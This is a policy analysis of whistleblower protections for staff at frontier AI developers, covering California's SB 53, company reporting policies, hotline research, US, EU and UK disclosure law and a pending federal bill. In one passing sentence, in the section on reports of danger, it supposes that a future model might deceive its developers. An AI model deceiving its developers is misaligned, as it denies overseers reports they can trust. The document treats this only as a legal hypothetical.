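A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that this definition leaves out contractors, consultants, outside auditors and employees whose work does not directly address such risks. An evaluator who tests models for dangerous abilities almost certainly qualifies, but a press officer told to cut a sentence from the system card may not, even though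 few others would know about the cut. Luskin also points out that the law requires anonymity but does not spell out confidentiality, so an employee who gives her name has less assurance about who will see it.

SB 53 does not specify who investigates a complaint or how soon they must finish. It also doesn't stop an ordinary manager from handling a complaint about himself. The law's civil penalty does not cover a failure to provide an internal channel. An employee could ask a court to order the company to provide one, and the court could make the company pay her legal fees if she won, but few employees will want to sue their employer over this.

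### What the companies have published

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies and campaigns for those companies to publish their internal policies. Its comparisons are useful, but it is judging companies on its own demand. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer had published. Anthropic had published a narrower one, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published none. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. AIWI would not name the company.

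Whether a company has "published" a whistleblowing policy depends partly on which documents count. When the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed developers for *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Google DeepMind pointed to Google's public code of conduct and mentioned several internal policies. The institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Meta 8 out of 10 for the accessibility of its policy, which is hard to reconcile with AIWI's verdict. The two groups may have looked at different documents, since every company listed on an American stock exchange needs a procedure for complaints about its accounts. In the institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said its policy was private because it "only applies to xAI employees".

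For OpenAI, the table uses the company's January 2026 policy. Most of the other entries are companies' survey answers from November 2025, which outsiders can't check because they haven't seen the policies.

| Company | Public policy, January 2026 | Anonymous reports | Who handles them | What the employee is told | When the board hears | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, and OpenAI says it can't trace the sender | Compliance team | For misconduct, acknowledgement within 2 business days and an update within 30 days; for safety concerns, notice when the review ends | When staff consider it appropriate | OpenAI |
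| Anthropic | Only for breaches of its safety framework | Yes, with technical protection | Responsible Scaling Officer, for breaches of the framework | No deadline in its survey answers | Not stated in its survey answers | AIWI; Future of Life Institute |
| Google DeepMind | Code of conduct only | Yes, with technical protection | Board or audit committee, compliance or legal staff, and human resources | Acknowledgement within 7 days, update within 30, outcome within 90 | Employees can report to a board member or committee | Future of Life Institute |
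| xAI | No | Yes, but with no specified technical protection | Compliance or legal department | No deadlines | No board member among the listed recipients | Future of Life Institute |
| Meta | No, by AIWI's count | No survey answer | No survey answer | No survey answer | No survey answer | AIWI |

All four companies that answered claimed that their investigators could examine senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. If true, this addresses one of the worst problems an internal channel can have. But the claim alone is weak evidence, because xAI made it too while specifying no deadlines and no technical protection for anonymity.

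Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered that their policies explicitly cover misleading communications about AI capabilities to regulators, evaluators or the public, the option most relevant to misreporting. OpenAI did not tick that option, and xAI ticked only violations of laws and regulations. A false system card can violate SB 53, so employees at all four companies could report one as a breach of the law if they knew the law well enough to realise this.

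OpenAI introduced its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. It published its first policy on reporting concerns that October, after a public row over restrictive exit agreements. AIWI reviewed the 2024 policy and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. AIWI judged that the January 2026 revision at least partly addressed eight of them, though OpenAI told the group it had started the revision before receiving the recommendations.

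AIWI also found that the new text does not commit OpenAI to monthly updates or to quarterly reports to officers and directors, both of which SB 53 requires. OpenAI has to provide them anyway, and may well do so, but an employee who reads only the policy won't know that she is entitled to a monthly update and won't notice if the company fails to send one.

Anthropic's published reporting policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. AIWI stresses that other violations of law fall under internal policies that Anthropic had not released. Employees can report anonymously through NAVEX, a commercial reporting system, and outside research and evaluation partners can apparently use it too. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two other ways to raise safety concerns, an emergency alert system and a general forum for suggesting improvements.

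Opening the channel to outside testers is an advantage because they may be the first to notice that a developer has left out their results. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the proposed federal law would not cover employees of outside evaluation organisations.

### The missing test

Suppose a large developer plans to release a model on March 20. On March 2, an evaluator notices that the draft system card leaves out a February test in which the model helped untrained volunteers fix their mistakes in growing a virus. She tells her manager, who had approved the draft. He replies that the test was unsound because some volunteers had seen the material before.

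He may be right, but he is judging a complaint about his own decision, and the only record of the complaint may be a chat message. If she accepts his answer, the company publishes the system card without the test, and nobody else there learns of the disagreement.

She could use the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires. The company would have to give her a first update by about April 2, almost two weeks after the release. It would also have to share complaints with its directors quarterly, but if it last did so in February, it could wait until June to do so again. The company could therefore comply with the law and still publish the false report long before any director heard about her complaint.

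Another difficulty is that the SB 53 channel is for reports that the developer "violated" the transparency rules, and a developer with only an unpublished draft has not violated them yet. A sensible company would not reject her complaint on this technicality, but a hostile one could, so she would do better to argue that the test result itself points to a catastrophic risk.

Her anonymity is also hard to protect, because perhaps four people worked on the February test and she can't describe the omission without mentioning that test. If she writes only that "the system card is incomplete", investigators won't know where to look. OpenAI warns its staff that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague.

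At OpenAI, a complaint could take either of two routes under the *Raising Concerns Policy* (OpenAI, 2026), which was revised in January. The Compliance team could treat it as possible misconduct, which includes breaking laws on AI testing or intentionally breaking company policy. The team would then check for conflicts of interest, which should keep a manager named in the complaint from investigating it. It would then assign an investigator to gather documents and interview the people involved.

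Compliance could instead treat the missing test as an "AI safety concern", a category that includes gaps in testing and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework. Staff would then ask whether the right people had made the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation, and its policy describes no conflict-of-interest check for it. Compliance could end up consulting the manager as its subject expert. He could truthfully say that he had considered the test and decided to leave it out, and the review might end there.

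OpenAI has a reasonable argument for the lighter process. Researchers often disagree about whether a test was any good, and a misconduct inquiry into every disagreement would make people afraid to exercise judgment. The argument works for disputes about whether a model is safe enough to release, but it is weaker when the question is whether a published document omits something important, because an investigator can answer much of that from the records.

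An investigator from outside the manager's team could compare the draft with the full list of tests in an afternoon, then ask him when he rejected the missing test. A note about the contaminated volunteers would support him if it was written in February, but not if it was written on March 3. The remedy could be two sentences in the system card giving the result and explaining why the team distrusts it, so nobody has to prove that he meant to deceive.

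An investigator examining a senior executive's conduct needs enough authority to contradict that executive. Employees also need another route if they suspect the person who normally receives complaints. At Anthropic, for example, complaints about the safety framework go to the officer who oversees it. Under the framework as it stood in 2025, complaints about that officer's own conduct were to go to the board.

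If an employee pointed out the omission in writing and the company published the draft unchanged, the company would be in a worse legal position because it could hardly rely on SB 53's good-faith exception. Executives therefore have a strong reason to take written complaints seriously, but also a reason to prefer that employees raise concerns orally.

### Evidence from company hotlines

No published study measures how well internal channels work at frontier AI developers, so the best evidence comes from much larger and older companies. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data covered 2004 to 2017 and came from NAVEX, the vendor whose system Anthropic uses.

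Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* describes research that compared companies by how actively they used their internal whistleblowing systems. A system counted as more active if more employees took part, their reports contained more information and managers followed up more often. Companies with more active systems later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines.

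Companies with more internal reports ended up in court less often, which is surprising if reports simply track misconduct. But the hotlines may not be the cause, since well-run companies may both encourage complaints and break fewer laws. Even NAVEX Global's *Strength in Numbers* (2018), a summary from a company that sells hotlines, describes the main finding as a correlation.

The result doesn't apply well to a small AI laboratory. The companies in the study received roughly 2,000 reports each, enough to see a pattern. A team that tests whether models can help people make biological weapons might have a dozen members and make one complaint in three years. A year without complaints could mean that nothing went wrong or that everyone was afraid to speak. Lawsuits and fines are also a poor measure of misreporting, because a developer could hide a dangerous test result for years without being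 sued or fined.

Stubben and Welch warn that managers may distrust reporting systems because opponents can later subpoena the records. An AI company that expects lawsuits from attorneys general and campaign groups has more reason than most to worry about this.

In *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes tested company hotlines by making four different inquiries about alleged misconduct to nearly 250 companies. One in five companies had an obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong website. Most companies responded promptly once a report got through. An earlier version of the study, *The Difficulty of Being Good*, also found that companies were more likely to discourage anonymity if regulators had recently punished them or if they probably had weak internal controls, although employees at such companies may need anonymity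 most.

An AI laboratory could easily copy Soltes's method. A director could submit a made-up complaint about a missing test, then see who replied, how long it took and whether the complaint reached the board. This would expose a broken form or a lost message but, like Soltes's inquiries, could not show whether the company would delay a valuable product because of a real complaint.

The Journal of Accountancy describes research in which some common ways of running fraud hotlines made employees less willing to report. Many companies consider outside administration best practice, but hiring a vendor does not guarantee an effective hotline.

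### Should an employee report internally first?

Speed is the best reason to start inside the company. Employees can correct a draft system card before the developer publishes it, but state officials can't, and an attorney general may have no violation to pursue until publication. A colleague who understands the test can also judge within hours whether the result is real or caused by a faulty script, while a government lawyer would probably have to find an expert first.

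Internal reports also keep dangerous information among people who already have it. A precise complaint about a virus experiment, for example, may contain details that would help a criminal. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. That risk is a better reason for officials to handle reports carefully than for keeping them uninformed. SB 53 already exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests.

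Most whistleblowers seem to report internally first. AIWI's campaign post *Call on AI Companies* cites Securities and Exchange Commission data showing that three-quarters of the agency's whistleblower award recipients had first raised the problem internally. In Transformer's article, a journalist writes that almost all the whistleblowers he had worked with had tried an official channel and failed before approaching the media. Neither source shows how often internal reporting works, because an employee whose company fixes the problem has no reason to contact a regulator or a reporter. But both suggest that employees who report externally have rarely bypassed the company out of impatience or disloyalty.

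The argument against reporting internally first is that it exposes the employee to the people with the most power over her career. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure alone does not show that internal reporting is riskier. If nine in ten whistleblowers report internally, nine in ten retaliation cases would involve internal reports even if both routes were equally risky. A fair comparison would also need the number of people who used each route and suffered no harm.

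A stronger objection is that the people who run the channel may be protecting the company. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders to avoid most internal channels, especially those run by the legal department, because company lawyers have a duty to the company and no obligation to tell the government what they learn. OpenAI has partly answered this criticism by putting its Compliance team in charge. But AIWI considers the team's independence unclear, and the policy gives employees no way to appeal the outcome.

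Delay can also make an internal complaint backfire. The company can keep promising the evaluator an answer until the model is released on March 20, when her warning loses most of its value. By then, she has also revealed what she knows to anyone who might want to alter the records.

Reporting internally first makes sense if the omission looks like a mistake, someone uninvolved can receive the complaint, and there is enough time to fix the draft. If the people who would judge the complaint approved the false text, or if evidence might disappear, the employee has good reason to go to the authorities early. She can sometimes do both. OpenAI's policy allows staff to contact an outside authority without telling the company, and SB 53 lets covered employees use the California attorney general's whistleblower hotline. AIWI recommends talking to an independent lawyer before escalating anything serious,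 partly because legal protection for an internal report depends on what it is about and who receives it.

A company could refuse to publish a system card while a specific complaint about its accuracy is open. Someone who had no part in approving the text would have, say, five working days to decide the complaint, and a board committee would see the decision before release. An unfounded complaint could delay a release by a week, which matters when developers are racing to release models, and a disgruntled employee might abuse the rule. The company could reduce these risks by requiring the complaint to identify a particular test or sentence. SB 53 does not require any of this, but it does require a "reasonable" process, so one could argue that a company should look into a complaint about a safety report before publishing the report.

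## Which disclosures the law protects

An employee who cannot resolve a concern inside the company, or who does not trust it, can go to the authorities. Before she does, she needs to know whether her report would be a protected disclosure, meaning that the law forbids her employer to punish her for it. That depends on her job, what she reports, how good her reasons are for believing it and who receives it. If she does not meet the law's requirements on any one of these points, she can lose protection even if everything she reported was true.

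No American law protects all private employees who report wrongdoing. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written by the legal think tank LawAI while SB 53 was still a draft, describes a patchwork of federal laws that cover particular industries, such as railways and food processing, and state laws that fill some of the gaps. No federal law specifically covers AI workers, so they depend mostly on the law of the state they work in. California's law matters most because most frontier developers have their headquarters there.

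### The laws compared

| Law or bill | Who can speak | About what | On what belief | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | A violation of federal, state or local law | Reasonable cause to believe it | A government agency; a manager; a colleague who can investigate or correct the violation |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers' employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A violation of SB 53's transparency rules; a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk | Reasonable cause to believe it | The state attorney general; a federal authority; a manager; another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem |
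| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees; some individual contractors | A violation of law; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Reasonable belief | A supervisor; a public body, normally after trying to notify the employer |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | Employees of listed companies, their subsidiaries and their contractors | Certain federal frauds; violations of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules | Reasonable belief | A federal agency; Congress; a supervisor or a colleague who can investigate |
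| Dodd-Frank Act (US) | Employees of listed and private companies | A violation of securities law | Reasonable belief | The SEC, in writing, before the retaliation happens |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | Current and former workers, contractors, volunteers and others who learn of a breach through work | A breach of the AI Act, including one that is very likely to happen | Reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true | The company; a national authority or EU body; the public, on conditions |
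| UK protected-disclosure law (Employment Rights Act 1996) | Workers, including agency staff, but usually not volunteers or the self-employed | A crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to anyone's health or safety, or the concealment of any of these | Reasonable belief, including that the disclosure is in the public interest | The employer; a legal adviser; an official on a government list; others, including journalists, on strict conditions |
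| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | A violation of federal law; a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI | Reasonable belief | A supervisor or a colleague who can act; a regulator or law enforcement agency; the U.S. attorney general; Congress |

An employee keeps her protection under all these laws even if she was wrong, as long as she had reasonable grounds for her belief. Suppose an evaluator reports that a system card omits a dangerous result, and investigators later find that a software fault produced it. These laws still protect her if someone in her position could reasonably have trusted the result.

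SB 53 uses two standards. A covered employee may use the company's internal channel if she believes in good faith that a danger exists, but the ban on retaliation applies only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. An employee whose fear is honest but far-fetched can therefore use the channel but may not be protected.

The two securities laws help only if a false safety report also misleads investors. Sarbanes-Oxley mainly covers listed companies, although the Supreme Court extended it to employees of their contractors in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014). Dodd-Frank also covers private companies, but the Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that it protects only people who have already gone to the SEC, so an engineer fired after telling only her manager about a false statement to investors can't use it.

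The EU Directive covers the widest group of people, but it works through member states' national laws. An engineer in San Francisco can report a breach to Brussels, but she probably can't rely on French or Irish employment law if her American employer then dismisses her.

### Reports of lawbreaking and reports of danger

California's section 1102.5 protects only people who report lawbreaking. LawAI gives the example of a model that, after a little jailbreaking (tricking it into ignoring its safeguards), is extremely effective at helping people make biological weapons. The company knows this from its own tests and releases the model anyway. If the release breaks no law, section 1102.5 does not protect a tester who warns the government.

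New York's section 740 would protect the same tester because it also covers disclosures about a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. LawAI points out that Illinois has a similar rule for all employees, although Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among the states. An engineer in a developer's New York office might therefore be protected when giving officials a warning that a colleague in San Francisco could be fired for giving.

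The best reason to protect reports of danger is that lawmakers have not anticipated every harm a new model could cause. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face and warned a government body. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected the employee. Protecting reports of danger also lets engineers report what they understand. An evaluator can tell whether a test result is alarming but may not know which statute it violates, if any.

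For more than three decades, the federal Whistleblower Protection Act has protected government employees who disclose substantial and specific dangers, and courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court explained that such a warning should be judged by how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. The government had fired Chambers, the chief of the U.S. Park Police, after she told the *Washington Post* that a shortage of officers was endangering the public, but she eventually got her job back.

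These factors suit some AI dangers better than others. An evaluator who has watched untrained volunteers grow a virus with a model's help can explain who might misuse the model and how, and the danger begins at release. A researcher who suspects that a future version might deceive its developers has a much weaker claim. The harm may be far worse, but she can't say when or how likely it is to happen, and the court in *Chambers* warned that harm arising only under speculative or improbable conditions should not count. The standard may therefore fail to protect people who report the most uncertain risks, which are often the ones AI researchers worry about most.

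Employers, by contrast, worry that the standard would invite weak claims. An employee who thinks all frontier AI is reckless could call any release a danger, then claim retaliation when the company fires her for poor work. The word "specific" should exclude a general objection to AI, but the company may have to fight a lawsuit to establish this. LawAI suggests that lawmakers who want to protect trade secrets could limit the protection to reports made to a designated government office. This would also make mistaken reports less harmful, because a confidential warning takes up officials' time but does not damage the company's reputation.

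The AI Whistleblower Protection Act sets a harder test because it requires a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, not just the danger itself. Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, want Congress to delete these words. They argue that a whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that the company could defend itself by citing any response, however cosmetic.

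They somewhat overstate the burden. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* also protects someone who reasonably believes that the company has failed to respond, so she would not have to prove that it did. But an engineer who discovers a danger on Monday and reports it on Tuesday may not yet believe that anyone has failed to respond, because nobody has had time to. Read literally, the bill gives her a reason to wait, which lawmakers should not want if the danger is urgent.

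### How a ban on false reports helps employees

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so anyone who reports one to the government is reporting a violation of state law, which section 1102.5 protects. Section 1102.5 covers every employee in California, including those outside the small group covered by SB 53's own whistleblower section.

Before 2026, the tester in LawAI's example could tell officials that the model was dangerous, but her protection depended on finding a law that the company had broken. If the company now publishes a system card falsely claiming that the model gives no significant help with biological weapons, she can report that claim as a violation of the law, although the danger that worries her is the same.

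The duty of large developers to follow their own safety frameworks has a similar effect. If a company's framework forbids releasing a model above a certain danger threshold without extra safeguards, and the company does so anyway, an employee can report the violation. This is easier when the framework is specific, since employees have much less to report if the company has promised only "appropriate" safeguards.

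Section 1102.5 protects employees even when the state cannot fine the company. A smaller frontier developer faces no civil penalty under SB 53, but section 1102.5 still protects a receptionist there who sees proof of a lie about a test and reports it.

Section 1102.5 doesn't help an employee who reports a danger that her company has honestly disclosed. If a developer admits in its system card that its model can help someone make a biological weapon, and releases the model under a framework that permits this, she has no false statement or broken promise to report. SB 53 protects her only if she is a covered employee and the danger is great enough.

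A ban on false reports also helps evaluators who may need to disclose trade secrets to describe a test usefully. LawAI explains that the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people from lawsuits and prosecution for disclosing a trade secret, but only if they do so in confidence to an official or a lawyer and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Under such a ban, a false system card is a violation, so an evaluator who reports one in this way can safely include the test result that proves it. The Act does not protect an evaluator who discloses a trade secret to warn about a lawful danger.

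### SB 53's covered employees

SB 53's own protection covers only the safety staff who can use its internal channel. Critics object that other people may also see evidence of a danger. For example, a contractor may run the computers that store the test results, or an engineer on another team may read the results in a shared folder.

LawAI called the range of people protected by an earlier draft "close to ideal" because it included contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers. Legislators later removed all three groups, but they also broadened the disclosures the law protects. They lowered the danger threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and extended protection to reports of any violation of the transparency rules, not just false statements.

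Sarbanes-Oxley shows how much such definitions matter. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under that law, many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries, but an AI engineer with a grievance in 2026 can't count on Congress to close a similar gap in time.

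The second complaint is that the danger threshold is too high. A covered employee who reports a danger rather than a violation must have reasonable cause to believe that it fits the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which limits both the scale of the harm (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) and how it would happen. A finding that a model could shut down one hospital's computers and kill perhaps 20 patients would not meet that threshold.

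In LawAI's example, a model gives terrorists excellent instructions for bombing a building. The potential harm could exceed the threshold in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but the weapons in that definition don't include conventional explosives. Even a false public statement about the test might not violate the law, because the main ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk. The employee could still report the company if it had lied about following its framework.

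Legislators did not explain in SB 53 why they made the covered group so small. LawAI thought the draft was "clearly drafted to minimize controversy", which seems plausible because Governor Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before and developers were lobbying against whistleblower provisions over trade secrets. A small group also limits how many people can lawfully take a company's most sensitive results to officials.

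SB 53 could protect anyone with good evidence, as New York's law does, rather than only a small group. A better defence of the small group is that section 1102.5 already protects other employees who report lawbreaking. SB 53 only had to add protection for warnings about dangers that break no law, and safety staff are best placed to judge those. But expertise already matters under the requirement of reasonable cause. An accountant who raised an alarm after misreading a chart would probably fail that test, so excluding accountants is unnecessary.

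### Five people with the same information

Suppose a large developer in California publishes a system card that leaves out a test in which its model helped untrained volunteers grow a dangerous virus. Five people know about the omission.

The safety evaluator who ran the test has the strongest position. SB 53 and section 1102.5 both protect her if she tells the attorney general that the system card is misleading. She can also report the danger under SB 53, because a virus could plausibly kill more than 50 people. Her position is weaker if she speaks up while the system card is still a draft, since the company has not yet misled anyone. She would then do better to report the danger or refuse to approve the text, because section 1102.5 also protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity that would break the law. The EU Directive handles this more simply by covering breaches that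 are very likely to occur.

An engineer outside the safety team finds the same result while repairing a database. SB 53's protection does not cover him, but section 1102.5 does if he reports that the system card is false. If the company had published the result honestly, he would have no violation to report. He might still argue in court that his dismissal violated public policy, which judges sometimes accept without a specific statute. LawAI warns that it is hard to predict when they will, and he would be safer if he worked in New York.

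An academic who tested the model without pay has the least protection. She is not an employee under California law, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act defines an employer as someone who pays the person. The developer can retaliate by closing her account and refusing to work with her again. Sayidali and colleagues warn that companies can use their terms of service to do this when a researcher finds something inconvenient. If she did the work in Europe, she might count as a volunteer under the Directive.

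A paid tester at an outside evaluation organisation is only partly better off. As written, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would stop her employer from dismissing her for reporting the developer, but it would not prevent the developer from ending the organisation's access to its models. A small nonprofit that depends on such access might well discourage her from reporting. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover anyone to whom a developer has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, which would help both the academic and the employed tester.

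None of the American laws in the table protects a former employee who tells a journalist about the missing test. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect two auditors whom Boeing had fired for giving information to a Seattle newspaper. The company can't fire a former employee, but it could sue her or try to take back her shares.

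A whistleblower who goes public has a better chance of protection in Europe. The EU Directive protects her if she has reported the breach to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action, normally within three months. She can go public without reporting first if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. British law can protect her if, among other conditions, she believes the information is substantially true, does not act for personal gain and has already told her employer.

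Gitau and colleagues want similar conditions in the American bill. They describe protection for going directly to the public as unprecedented in the United States, which is broadly true for private employees, but government employees already have this protection. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to remove marshals from long flights.

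The main argument against protecting disclosures to journalists is that a public account of a virus experiment could teach someone how to repeat it. Lawmakers could protect people who disclose that a company omitted a dangerous test, but not the publication of the laboratory method. The public needs to know about the omission, and a reporter can explain it without describing the method.

### Where to send a tip

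California's attorney general runs a whistleblower hotline for reports of possible violations of state or federal law. SB 53 also lets covered employees use it to report catastrophic dangers. The office refers calls to the appropriate authority and must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must also publish a yearly anonymized summary of reports from covered employees, which should give the first indication of whether they use the hotline.

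The state's Office of Emergency Services must also let members of the public report critical safety incidents. The unpaid tester could use this route only after such an incident, and a false system card does not count as one. SB 53 also does not list the office among the recipients for a covered employee's warning about danger. The employee should send that warning to the attorney general, even though the office receives the developer's confidential risk summaries and might understand the warning better.

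In September 2026, New York's attorney general appealed to AI workers to come forward, but section 740 normally requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to notify her employer before she goes to a public body. She can skip this step if there is an imminent and serious danger to the public, or if she reasonably believes either that her supervisor would destroy evidence or that the supervisor already knows and will not act. An evaluator whose manager has approved a false system card can probably use the last exception, but a junior engineer who found the problem by chance might lose her protection by going straight to the state.

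In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and officials can send them follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox without learning their identity. Gitau and colleagues describe the tool as the first official whistleblowing channel specifically for AI. The Whistleblower Directive began to protect people who report breaches of the AI Act only on August 2, 2026, so the EU invited tips for more than eight months without offering this protection.

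British workers can report to the officials and regulators on a government list, which includes members of Parliament. The UK has no regulator for frontier AI, so a worker with evidence of a misleading system card has to choose someone from the list whose main job is something else.

In the United States, the SEC accepts online tips from anyone, including people outside the company. But its staff look for violations of securities law and may have no use for a warning about a virus. No federal office exists specifically to receive warnings from AI workers, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not create one. The Act would protect an engineer who sent details of a virus experiment to any member of Congress, but the member's staff might have no safe place to keep them. LawAI recommends designating an office with experience of handling sensitive information, and has suggested the Commerce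 Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Adding a designated office to the bill would be sensible.

### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has no threshold for computing power, revenue or deaths, so it would protect someone at a small medical AI company as well as an evaluator at a frontier developer. It also covers security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI, even if nobody has stolen anything. An engineer could therefore report that a model's weights were on a poorly protected server without first showing that this was illegal.

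The bill's main weakness in cases of misreporting is that the only legal violations it covers are federal ones. A system card that violates SB 53 does not necessarily violate federal law. Gitau and colleagues want to add state AI laws to the bill. Without that change, an employee who reports a false system card would have to connect it to a federal violation, such as deceiving consumers, or to a danger that the company has failed to address. If Congress also passed the FRONTIER Act, knowingly publishing a false transparency report would become a federal violation, and the whistleblower bill would protect people who reported it.

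Gitau and colleagues also want to add state regulators and attorneys general to the permitted recipients of disclosures. The present text may already include them, because it refers to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without requiring the agency to be federal. Congress could clarify this with a short amendment.

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the bill in May 2025. Although Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, the bill went to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. The following month, 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, showed no further action as of June 2026.

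In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Grassley's original bill already covered contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with adding them. They thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, but senators propose hundreds of amendments to the defence bill each year, and many never get a vote. Even if the Senate accepts one, negotiators from the two chambers can remove it.

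A third version, Section 113 of the U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), addressed retaliation against AI whistleblowers. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan later split this broad draft, which came before the FRONTIER Act, into separate bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped the bills could be recombined for a House vote in December.

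In late September, Grassley asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, but the attempt failed. Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on November 5 and did not identify anyone who objected. Even if the Senate had passed it, the bill could not have become law before the November elections. The House had left Washington in mid-September, and both chambers expected to be away for all of October, according to the Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate* (2026).

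Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on September 29 that talks on broader AI rules between Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were at a standstill and that no committee would act on a bill before the election. Klobuchar is also an original sponsor of the whistleblower bill, which is narrower and should be easier to agree on. If it doesn't pass before the session ends in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

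## Retaliation, remedies and agreements to stay silent

A law against retaliation lets an employee bring a claim after a company dismisses her for reporting a false system card. By then she has lost her salary, and the company holds most of the evidence. Her protection depends on what she has to prove, how long the case takes and what she can win. Many employees never report, because they have signed an agreement to stay silent or would have to risk shares worth more than their salary.

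### From dismissal to judgment

Suppose an evaluator at a large developer in California tells the state attorney general on April 1 that a system card leaves out a dangerous test result. On May 10, her manager dismisses her for missing deadlines. To win under SB 53, she has to show that the law protected her report and that the report was a "contributing factor" in her dismissal. She has to prove both by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that each is more likely than not.

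If she succeeds, the burden of proof shifts to the company. The law, as published by FindLaw, requires the company to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her for legitimate, independent reasons even if she had reported nothing. Courts usually explain this standard as "highly probable". She will probably lose if the company dismisses everyone who misses three deadlines, but the company will struggle to meet that standard if a colleague missed four and kept his job.

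She also needs evidence that her manager knew or suspected that she made the report. Reporting anonymously makes retaliation less likely but harder to prove, because the manager can say he did not know who complained.

Gitau and colleagues explain that California's SB 497, passed in 2023, presumes retaliation if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected report. The evaluator lost her job 39 days after her report. SB 53's whistleblower section does not include this presumption, so she should also sue under the state's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5. The company can still rebut the presumption with evidence of another reason, and a company can avoid it entirely by waiting more than 90 days to act.

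Section 1102.5 uses the same two stages of proof, as the California Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, who worked for a paint manufacturer, reported that his manager had told him to tint unpopular paint the wrong colour so that a shop would have to sell it cheaply. The company later dismissed him, citing poor performance. The court ruled that Lawson had to show only that his report had contributed to the dismissal, not that the company's explanation was false. The company then had to justify the dismissal.

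The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act divide the burden of proof in the same way. They differ from SB 53 mainly in procedure and in what the employee can win.

| | SB 53 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the claim starts | Court or the state Labor Commissioner | Labor Department; the employee can go to federal court if she has no final decision after 180 days | Labor Department, with a later route to federal court |
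| Deadline for the employee | Not stated; probably three years for a lawsuit | 180 days | Six years after the retaliation or three years after discovering the relevant facts, whichever is later, up to a limit of ten years |
| Employee must prove | The report was a contributing factor (more likely than not) | Same | Same |
| Employer must then prove | It would have done the same anyway (clear and convincing evidence) | Same | Same |
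| Money | Damages; the court may add legal fees | Back pay with interest, other losses and legal fees | Double back pay with interest, other losses and legal fees |
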